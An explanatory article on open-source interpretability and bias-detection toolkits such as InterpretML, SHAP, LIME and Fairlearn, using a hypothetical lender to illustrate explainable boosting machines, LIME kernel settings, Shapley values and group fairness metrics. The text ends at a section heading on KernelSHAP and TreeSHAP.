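# Open-source toolkits for interpretability and bias detection in machine learning models

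## What the toolkits are and the terms they use

Open-source toolkits for interpretability and bias detection are free software packages, mostly for the programming language Python, that developers use to inspect machine learning models. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Many models combine thousands of small rules or millions of numerical weights, so nobody can tell by reading one why it rejected a particular loan application, or whether it rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another.

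Interpretability packages such as InterpretML and SHAP help explain how a model arrives at its output. Fairness packages such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 compare the output across groups of people and offer ways to reduce the differences. Strictly, a toolkit is a package that offers several methods of either kind through one interface.

### A lender and 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loan applications. For each applicant, it knows the yearly income, length of credit history and postcode. These inputs are called features. The lender has used records of earlier borrowers to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, here people who will repay and people who will default. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output matches the known results of past loans as closely as possible.

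For a new applicant, the classifier takes the three features and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold, here 0.70, and lending to everyone at or above it. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model.

Each applicant belongs to group A (600 people) or group B (400 people). Group membership is a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts different treatment, and the lender does not show it to the model. But the model does get the postcode, and in this town three-quarters of group B (300 people) live in the eastern postcodes, compared with a tenth of group A (60 people). Guessing "group B" from an eastern postcode is therefore right five times in six. A permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute is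 called a proxy, and it means the model can still treat the groups differently when the attribute is hidden. The lender still needs a record of group membership to compare the groups, and keeps it in a separate file.

To count the model's errors, the lender also has to know who would have repaid. Real lenders know this only for the people to whom they lent. Suppose that this one ran a trial, lent to all 1,000, and afterwards compared the decisions that the model would have produced with what happened. There are four possible outcomes, and the table that counts them is a confusion matrix:

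| Outcome | Decision | Result | All | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | approve | repaid | 640 | 440 | 200 |
| False positive | approve | defaulted | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| False negative | refuse | repaid | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| True negative | refuse | defaulted | 140 | 60 | 80 |

The decision is right in 780 cases, an accuracy of 78%. A false positive costs the lender money, while a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have paid it back.

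### Explaining a model, and measuring what it does to groups

Suppose one of the refused applicants asks why. She earns 30,000 a year, has two years of credit history and lives in an eastern postcode. Her score is 0.55, and the average over all applicants is 0.75.

If the lender's model is a short list of rules or a weighted sum, an employee can trace the 0.55 step by step. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of model a glassbox. People can read its structure directly, so its explanations are exact, or "lossless" in the InterpretML website's wording. An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. A weighted sum of 300 features is also a glassbox, but few people would get much out of reading it.

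A blackbox explainer uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain any model, even one without a readable structure. Its explanations are usually approximations. LIME, one of the best known, runs the model on many altered copies of a single case and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, as described on the *lime* page of CRAN, the main archive of packages for the language R. The simple model approximates the original for cases similar to that one, but the approximation may be poor. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Users of a blackbox explainer have to check it, whereas a glassbox model's explanations are faithful by construction.

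Terms vary slightly between projects. Seldon, the company behind the package Alibi, sorts methods by the access they require. A black-box method needs only a function that returns predictions, while a white-box method needs access to the model's internals. Tree SHAP is a white-box method in this sense because it uses the branches of decision trees, but the model it explains may well combine hundreds of trees, in which case the model is not a glassbox.

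A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the applicant's score of 0.55. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole population, for instance that income affects the scores of the 1,000 applicants more than postcode does. The two can differ, since credit history could matter little on average and still be the reason an applicant who has none is rejected. Seldon defines a global method as one that "explains the model with respect to a set of instances", so the result depends on which instances are in the set.

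Local explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. It might divide the 0.20 difference between this applicant and the average into 0.10 for income, 0.06 for postcode and 0.04 for credit history. SHAP computes attributions called Shapley values, each of which is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. An explainer compares the applicant with a sample of cases called the background data. If that sample contained only approved applicants, the same prediction of 0.55 would leave a larger difference to divide. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with an income of 41,000.

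These explanations do not show how the lender's decisions differ between groups A and B. Even if the lender explained all 1,000 scores, group membership would not appear, because it is not an input to the model. An attribution of 0.06 to postcode is at most a hint of a difference between the groups. To compare them, the lender needs a group metric, a performance or decision rate that it computes separately for each group and then compares. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 80% in group A (480 of 600) and 55% in group B (220 of 400). This difference is large, but the rates do not show which feature produced it or whether it is unlawful.

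### The main packages

The papers behind LIME and SHAP date from 2016 and 2017, and most of the other packages followed within about three years. Companies wrote several of them, and some have since given up control of theirs. In September 2020, LF AI, a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, accepted three toolkits that IBM had released, including AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360 (LF AI, 2020).

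The release dates below for InterpretML, LIME, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 come from the *interpret-core*, *lime*, *fairlearn* and *aif360* pages on piwheels, an index that rebuilds Python packages for small computers. The dates for SHAP and Alibi come from SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) and Alibi's changelog (2024). PyPI's *dalex* page gives the date for the Python version of DALEX, and *DALEX* (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, 2026) documents the R version. The date for AI Explainability 360 comes from Safety CLI, a service that tracks security flaws in packages.

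| Package | Originator | Main function | Latest listed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretML | Microsoft | Trains glassbox models and explains blackbox ones | 0.7.8, March 2026 |
| SHAP | Scott Lundberg | Computes Shapley values for any model | 0.52.0, May 2026 |
| LIME | Marco Tulio Ribeiro | Explains single predictions with a simple stand-in model | 0.2.0.1, June 2020 |
| Alibi | Seldon | Local and global explanations, including counterfactuals | 0.9.6, April 2024 |
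| DALEX | Przemysław Biecek | Explains and compares models; the Python version also has fairness methods | Python 1.8.0, January 2026; R 2.5.4, July 2026 |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | Collects explanation algorithms for data and models | 0.3.0, July 2023 |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft | Computes group metrics and reduces differences | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 | IBM | Measures and reduces bias in data and models | 0.6.1, April 2024 |

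InterpretML and SHAP release new versions every few months, so their rows go out of date fastest. Fairlearn moves more slowly, with one release in October 2025 and the next in June 2026. In November 2026, the current version of LIME on PyPI, the index from which most Python users install packages, was still the one from 2020. An old release can compute good results, but it may not run alongside newer software. *shap 0.51.0* requires Python 3.11 or later (Lundberg, 2026), while AI Fairness 360 supports 3.8 to 3.11, according to its README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A lender that wants both packages in one installation therefore needs Python 3.11.

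Alibi is no longer strictly open source. In January 2024, Seldon moved it from the Apache licence to the Business Source License 1.1, which lets anyone read and modify the code but makes production use subject to the owner's terms. Seldon describes the package as "source-available" in the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The lender could experiment freely with the current version, but it would want a lawyer to read the licence before running it on live applications.

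Four other toolkits come up often. Captum, from Meta, explains neural networks built with the PyTorch library. In 2021, Alibi's developers brought their version of the integrated gradients method closer to Captum's. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, audits a table of decisions, outcomes and group memberships, and does not need the model. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox combines error analysis, explanations and fairness metrics in one set of dashboards. Google's What-If Tool lets a user edit a case on screen and see how the prediction changes, without writing code.

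AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, the two toolkits that specialize in fairness, are broader than their one-line descriptions suggest. The AI Fairness 360 README has fifteen entries under bias mitigation alone, and its developers acknowledge that the choice may be confusing. The "explanations" they also promise are explanations of the metrics, so they would not tell a loan applicant why the lender refused her. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the toolkit's mitigation algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported metrics can quantify.

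### What InterpretML contains

InterpretML has both kinds of interpretability method in one package. Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana created it at Microsoft and released it in 2019 under the permissive MIT licence. A September 2025 copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms' *interpret* page lists nine methods.

Five are glassbox models. Linear and logistic regression, which count here as one type, add up weighted features. A decision tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no branches, and a decision rule list tries if-then rules in order until one applies. Automatic piecewise linear regression (APLR) builds curves from straight segments. The package's own speciality, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results.

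The remaining four are blackbox explainers. LIME and the SHAP Kernel Explainer explain individual predictions, and the SHAP Kernel Explainer does so by estimating Shapley values from the model's predictions alone. Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Morris sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and measures how much the output changes.

Nori and colleagues set out four design principles, which explain much of how the package behaves. "Ease of comparison" means that every method uses the same few commands. A developer fits a model, asks for a global or local explanation and passes it to a single display function, which can also show several explanations together. Their stated reason is that the field was new, with many methods and no clear best one. A common interface does not settle what a developer should conclude when two explanations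 disagree.

Under two related principles, "stay true to the source" and "play nice with others", the developers use reference algorithms where they can and build on existing packages, such as lime and shap, instead of rewriting them. Users therefore get each method as its inventors published it, including weaknesses that even a good wrapper doesn't fix. The last principle, "take what you want", lets users install parts of the package separately. A lender, for example, can run computationally heavy explanations on a server without installing the graphics components.

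None of the nine methods is a group metric, though the README includes fairness among the package's purposes, with the question "Does my model discriminate?" A readable model can help answer this, since an employee of the lender could see how many points an applicant loses for an eastern postcode. But the 80% and the 55% have to be calculated with another tool, such as Fairlearn.

### Debugging, auditing and answering the applicant

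The same README lists debugging, regulatory compliance and human trust as reasons for interpretability, though the evidence for them differs.

A rough explanation is often good enough for a developer at the lender who suspects that the model has picked up something silly, because the developer has the model, the training data and the repayment records, and can train a new version the same day. LIME only has to suggest what to test. If it points to postcode, the developer removes postcode, retrains the model and checks the errors again for evidence.

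An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a consumer group, has far less to work with. The auditor may be able to submit made-up applications and receive scores, or may have only a file of past decisions, which limits the choice of method. Of the thirteen explanation methods in Seldon's table for Alibi, seven can run on a prediction function alone. Three more assume a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough for the explainer to calculate slopes, and the last three need the model itself.

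An auditor also can't assume that the lender is being candid. If the lender's own staff computed the explanations and chose the background data, the auditor has little more than the lender's account of its model. Counts by group are harder to misrepresent, but the auditor needs the protected attribute to compute them, and some assurance that the file lists the people who applied.

The refused applicant needs reasons that apply to her own case and to the model in use that day, rather than the fact that income matters most on average. In the United States, the lender must send her an adverse action notice stating its reasons for turning her down. If an unfaithful explanation identifies the wrong feature, the lender has put a false reason in writing, whereas a developer misled by the same explanation loses only an afternoon of work. The applicant may also want to know what she could change before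 applying again. An attribution of 0.10 to income does not contain that information, so the lender would have to compute a counterfactual.

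## Glassbox models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

A lender that must put its reasons in writing can avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model its employees can read. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the simplest candidate is logistic regression, but it adds up its inputs using fixed weights. Another 1,000 of yearly income therefore changes the sum by the same amount for someone earning 20,000 as for someone earning 200,000, though it presumably does more for the poorer borrower's ability to repay.

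A generalized additive model (GAM), a type that statisticians introduced in the 1980s, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for the lender is the probability of repayment. Each x is a feature, and its curve f converts the feature's value into points. The intercept b₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. A plain sum of points could come to 1.3 or −0.2, which can't be probabilities, so the link function g puts the probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. For yes-or-no outcomes that scale is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%.

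Separate curves cannot express that a short credit history matters less for a high earner. InterpretML's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) therefore adds terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A line chart can show each feature's curve and a heatmap can show each pair term, so a person can still inspect every part of the model.

### How an EBM learns its curves

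Training first divides each numerical feature into bins, up to 1,024 according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page. Each bin holds roughly the same number of cases, so the bins are narrower where there are more borrowers. Missing values get their own bin. Categories with fewer than ten cases share a bin, so the lender's postcodes with fewer than ten borrowers would all receive the same points.

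The algorithm then builds up the points in very small steps. Each step uses a single feature, say income, and fits a tiny decision tree to the model's remaining errors. The tree usually has one split, such as below or above 28,000. The algorithm multiplies the tree's output by the learning rate, 0.015 by default for classification, and adds the result to the income curve. It does the same for credit history, then postcode, then income again, cycling through the features for up to 50,000 rounds. It holds back 15% of the cases and stops early if 100 rounds pass without improvement on them.

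The low learning rate matters when features overlap. With large steps, the model would attribute everything the features share to whichever one it trained on first. Nori and colleagues chose a rate so low that the order of the features should make no difference.

EBMs are still usually described as training on features in rotation. Since February 2024, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, training has also included greedy steps, each on the feature expected to bring the largest improvement. The default is ten greedy steps for every step in rotation. This can improve accuracy, but it can also change the curves, so a lender that updates the package and retrains on the same records may give the same applicants somewhat different reasons unless it sets the greedy ratio to 0.

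By default, the whole procedure runs 14 times, each time on a different random part of the data, and the final curve is the average of the 14, a technique called bagging. The spread of the 14 curves determines the error bars, which are typically wide where there are few borrowers, such as at very high incomes. The bars reflect how much the curve depends on which borrowers are in the sample. If the records are skewed, all 14 curves will be skewed in the same way, and the bars can still be narrow.

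The software fits pairs of features last. According to SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines* page, an algorithm named FAST ranks the possible pairs by how much each could reduce the remaining errors, and the software then boosts the selected pairs on those errors. The default for classification is three pairs per feature, so a model with 20 features would get 60 of the 190 possible pairs.

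A pair table can also absorb effects that belong to one feature alone. Suppose the table for income and credit history gives −0.3 points for a low income with a short history, −0.1 for a low income with a long one, +0.1 for a high income with a short history and +0.3 for a high income with a long one, and that each cell holds equally many borrowers. A high income adds 0.4 whatever the history, and a long history adds 0.2 whatever the income, so two single-feature curves could represent the whole table. Purification moves such effects into those curves and leaves in the table only what they cannot express, here four zeros. The predictions stay the same, but readers no longer mistake these effects for an interaction.

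The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To score an applicant, the software finds the right bin in each table, adds the points to the intercept and converts the sum into a probability.

### One prediction, added up

Suppose the lender offers a second, riskier kind of loan and trains an EBM for it, with three single-feature curves and no pairwise interactions. A man with one year of credit history applies.

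| Term | Applicant's value | Points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | same for everyone | +0.4 |
| Income | 24,000 | −0.6 |
| Credit history | 1 year | −0.5 |
| Postcode | western | +0.1 |
| Sum | | −0.6 |

The probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35. With the lender's usual threshold of 0.70, it refuses him.

This explanation is exact because it is the same calculation as the prediction. The lender did not have to fit a second model or choose background data. A SHAP explanation of an opaque model also adds up to the prediction, but the model does not compute its output by adding those numbers. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, checked the arithmetic on a 702-term model of disease progression. For the six patients whose results he printed, the sum of the terms matched the model's prediction to seven decimal places.

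The points are exact in log-odds but do not convert to a fixed number of percentage points. Without the −0.6 for income, this applicant would have a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.35. For someone whose other terms came to 3.0, the same −0.6 would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.92. An employee who writes to the applicant can rank the terms but should not tell him that his income lowered his probability by 60%.

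### Accuracy from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with four other models on five public datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset (cases) | EBM | LightGBM | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
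| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom churn (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.685 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

LightGBM and XGBoost are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees that each use several features. The EBM comes first or ties for first on four of the five datasets. But all models ran on their default settings, and LightGBM's 0.685 probably reflects unsuitable settings more than any weakness of boosted trees. Five datasets is also a very small sample, and the heart disease data covers only 303 patients. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.887 for a default EBM on heart disease data. Tuning changed this to 0.886 and hardly changed the AUROC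 on the income and fraud data, although it cut training time on the income data from about 240 seconds to 26.

A much larger comparison is now available. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables. They tuned most models by trying 200 random settings, and they rate models by Elo, the system that chess players use. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses, and a default random forest is fixed at 1,000. *TabArena* is a living benchmark, to which developers keep adding models. By November 2026, the version in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, covered 99 methods. A few of its ratings:

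| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (default) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost (tuned) | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Random forest (tuned) | 1,138 | 1,151 | 1,130 |
| Linear (tuned) | 949 | 1,027 | 397 |

Based on these Elo ratings, tuned XGBoost should beat a tuned EBM on about two in three datasets overall, and on six in seven for regression, where the task is to predict a quantity. For classification, which is the lender's problem, XGBoost should win only about 60% of the time, and with default settings the EBM rates slightly higher, at 1,245 to 1,225. Elo doesn't account for the margin of each win, so some of XGBoost's wins may be very narrow.

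The R version of InterpretML still describes EBMs as being "as accurate as random forests and gradient boosted trees" (Jenkins, Nori and colleagues, 2026, *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models*). The benchmark supports this claim for random forests on classification. The claim is roughly true for boosted trees too, but only if they haven't been tuned.

The more serious competition now comes from tabular foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular. Developers train these neural networks in advance on large collections of tables, and the networks then make predictions from a user's records without further training. Kumo-Tabular should beat the tuned EBM on about 98 datasets in 100. This gap is recent, since Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that such models were dominant mainly on small datasets. Loan data do not quite fit the benchmark, though, because it leaves out tasks in which conditions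 change over time. A lender trains a model on loans from one economy and uses it to predict repayment in the next.

Some researchers want to build readable structure into foundation models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 method that uses a pretrained network to estimate all the curves of an additive model in one pass.

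### Rule lists and point scores

Some glassbox models are far smaller than an EBM. A rule list from the algorithm CORELS predicts whether a person in the criminal justice system will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS found these rules by minimizing the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS includes a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

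A scoring system assigns whole-number points, as doctors' risk charts do. The RiskSLIM algorithm produced one with five lines for predicting rearrest within three years. For example, two or more prior arrests add one point, and being 40 or over at release subtracts one. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 50%, 73% and 88%. These are log-odds of 0, 1 and 2, so the chart is an additive model too. Its curves are reduced to single steps, and a clerk can add up the points without a computer.

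The other glassbox models in InterpretML differ in how much performance they lose for such brevity. Tuned linear models are well behind the EBM in the ratings above, while APLR, which uses straight-segment curves, has a rating of 1,144 over all 51 datasets.

### Constraining and editing the curves

People can object to a model's curves because they can see them. If the lender's income curve dips between 40,000 and 45,000, a borrower whose pay rises into that range loses points. The dip probably comes from a few chance defaults in the training data. A monotonicity constraint prevents such dips by requiring that the curve never fall.

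InterpretML recommends applying the constraint after training. If the developer imposes it before training, the algorithm may recreate the dip through a correlated feature, where developers are unlikely to look for it. After training, the software can replace the income curve with the closest one that never falls. This corrects only that curve, so any pair term that includes income can still contain a dip. The corrected curve also no longer has error bars.

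The software does not check whether the constraint is sensible. In a model of who buys caravan insurance, Greenwell found that the curve for the number of car policies rose up to two policies and then fell. He would have expected a steady rise, but he forced the curve to fall throughout to demonstrate the function.

Experts can also redraw a curve by hand. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a free browser tool for this. In its example, doctors edit the age curve in a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, replacing the part between 81 and 87 with a gradual rise that fits their medical knowledge. One panel shows the model's accuracy as they edit, another describes the patients affected, and a third keeps a history where the doctors can record their reasons and undo changes. A later paper on the tool, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), presents such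 edits as a way to align a model with its users' knowledge and values. An auditor would want to read the edit history, because a lender could use the same tool to add points anywhere on a curve.

Deleting a term from a trained EBM has a different effect from retraining without the feature. If the lender deletes the postcode term, the curves for income and credit history don't change. If it retrains without postcode, those curves can capture some of the information that postcode carried, including information about group membership.

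### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks glassbox models should be more than an option. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not rely on an opaque model with an explanation where a readable model would do.

Part of the argument is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of people, it is wrong about the rest, and the user can't tell which people those are. It may also match most of the black box's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found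 that race contributed, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may use only features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Even then, the score could still treat racial groups differently.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In a 2018 competition by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed the results by 1% at most. Interpreting the models and then correcting the data improved the results much more.

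Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. When data are limited, many models are usually about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a readable one. Liyanage and Thayasivam incidentally provide a small example of such models. Their default EBM for the income data had an AUROC of 0.929, and sex was its fourth most important term. In a version tuned to reduce differences between the sexes, the AUROC was 0.928 and sex ranked tenth. But finding a readable model can be computationally hard, as Rudin acknowledges, and many organizations have no analysts trained to do it.

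The *TabArena* ratings are the best evidence against calling the trade-off a myth, since the leading opaque models now beat the EBM almost everywhere. There is a partial answer in Rudin's paper, where she argues that a contest on fixed datasets leaves out the gains from reading a model and repairing the data. A defender of black boxes could reply that a developer can use an EBM to repair the data and then train a foundation model on it. Even one percentage point less accuracy means ten more wrong decisions among the lender's 1,000 applicants, and an exact explanation is of little help to a reliable borrower whom a better model would have approved.

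How much this matters depends on the stakes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) accepts any black box where bad results have no serious consequences, and Rudin does not object to that, because her argument concerns high-stakes decisions. For those, she considers banning a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also considers a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule makes sense whether or not readable models are generally as accurate, because it requires measuring their accuracy on the task at hand. InterpretML makes that measurement easy, and a lender whose EBM is within a fraction of a point of its black box's accuracy would have a hard time justifying the black box.

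### Where additive models fall short

An exact explanation can still be arbitrary. Suppose the lender adds monthly salary to its EBM, which already has yearly income. The two features carry nearly the same information, so the −0.6 for the refused man's income might be split into −0.3 for each. His probability stays at 0.35, but his largest negative term changes from income to credit history, at −0.5. Both explanations are exact for their own model, yet the applicant would receive a different main reason only because the lender stored his pay twice. Grouping related features before ranking them helps with obvious duplicates like these, but is harder with features that overlap only in part, such as income and postcode.

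An EBM can also become too large to read easily, because it generally keeps a curve for every feature, useful or not. The disease model with 702 terms has 369 features, and Greenwell concedes that a model with hundreds of terms is much less transparent. He cut it to about 23 terms with the LASSO, a method that shrinks weak terms to zero. The error on test patients fell slightly, from 0.267 to 0.262, but he picked the cut with the lowest error on those same patients, which makes the result look better than it is. InterpretML's suggested routine for feature pairs is simpler. The developer starts with more pairs than they want and drops the least important.

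The method also needs features that are meaningful on their own. A curve for the brightness of one pixel wouldn't help a reader understand how a model recognizes a dog, since the dog can appear anywhere in the picture. Raw text has a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and add up the similarities. A reader can follow how the similarities are added up, but not how the network measures them.

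Finally, the curves describe how the model scores applicants, which may differ from what causes people to repay. The refused applicant lost 0.5 points for his short credit history. People with long histories may repay more often because they are older or have steadier jobs, and the history itself may have no effect. If he takes out a credit card he doesn't need and waits five years, the model will give him more points even if he is no more likely to repay.

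## Explaining single predictions with LIME and SHAP

Suppose the lender finds that boosted trees beat an EBM on its own loans and decides to use them. When a refused applicant asks for reasons, the lender's employees have only hundreds of trees to consult, not a table of points. They can still run the model as often as they like, which LIME and SHAP both require.

### How LIME explains one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method is meant for models that are too complicated to summarize as a whole but may be approximately linear around any one case.

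The developer first chooses an interpretable representation, a list of easily understood yes-or-no facts about the case. These could be the presence of particular words in an email, or "income between 25,000 and 35,000" and "eastern postcode" for a loan applicant. LIME makes altered copies of the case by switching off a random selection of these facts, and runs the model on each copy.

Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of a copy z is

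πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original case, D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has only 0.02.

LIME then looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the score from the lender's model, and z′ is the same copy written as yes-or-no facts. The sum is the weighted squared gap between the two models, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite above K features, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the LASSO, then fits their weights by ordinary least squares and presents those weights as the explanation.

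The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the model takes to score the copies. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have been less accurate on posts from outside that collection.

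### The settings that change a LIME explanation

A LIME user has to choose the representation, the distance measure, the kernel width, the number of copies and K. The kernel width is the hardest to justify, because "near" has no natural meaning for a mixture of incomes and postcodes.

Take the applicant who earns 30,000 and has a score of 0.55. Suppose the developer lets LIME vary her income as a number, and that the model has a chance dip around her income:

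| Income in the copy | Score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 25,000 | 0.60 |
| 30,000 | 0.55 |
| 35,000 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.90 |

If the kernel is so narrow that only the three middle rows count, the fitted line falls by 0.01 for every extra 1,000 of income. If it is so wide that all five rows count equally, the line rises by about 0.016. The two explanations would therefore differ on whether a higher income counts for or against her. The narrow line describes the model better if she gets a small pay rise, and the wide line does if she takes a new job at 50,000.

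The number of copies matters because LIME picks them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness because distant copies have little weight. But Afful (2025), in *ExplainBench*, lists variation between runs as a known problem, especially with many features, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines sources of uncertainty in LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. More copies reduce the noise, but they can't correct a poor choice of kernel.

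A small K makes the explanation short but may drop a feature that mattered. The representation also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches of the picture on and off won't reveal the reason, because the tone is in all of them. Users can at least measure how closely the fitted line follows the model's scores on the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting that figure with the explanation. For the five rows above, the lender would see from it that a straight line is a poor summary.

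### Shapley values

LIME's weights need not add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, so an employee can't use them to account for the whole difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed SHAP so that its weights do add up to it. SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

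Suppose a model has two features and scores applicants from 0 to 100. With neither feature known, the best guess for an applicant is the average score of 50. With only her income known it is 60, with only her credit history 70, and with both 100. There are 50 points to explain, and how many of them each feature adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
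| Income, then history | 10 | 40 |
| History, then income | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages, 20 and 30, are the Shapley values. Together, the two features add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. These extra points count toward whichever feature is added second, so averaging over both orders splits them equally.

In general, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

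φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each share is 1/2. With three, the shares are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

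Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the score, here 50 + 20 + 30 = 100.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case receives 0.
- Consistency: if the lender changes the model so that income adds at least as much as before in every combination, income's attribution cannot fall.

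Other papers start from a different list of properties. The list in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) includes symmetry and linearity. Symmetry requires equal attributions for features with interchangeable roles. Linearity means that a feature's attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each model.

Some plausible shortcuts violate consistency. An older method for trees, named after its inventor Saabas, follows the applicant down the tree and credits each change in the expected score to the feature used at that branch. This amounts to considering the features in a single order. In the case above, a tree that splits on income first would give income 10 and history 40. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a feature's Saabas value can fall when a model is changed to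 depend more on that feature.

However, the proof takes v as given. A model trained on income and credit history usually can't run with one field empty, so someone has to decide how to calculate v when only income is known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls this step "non-trivial", and most disputes about SHAP concern it.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

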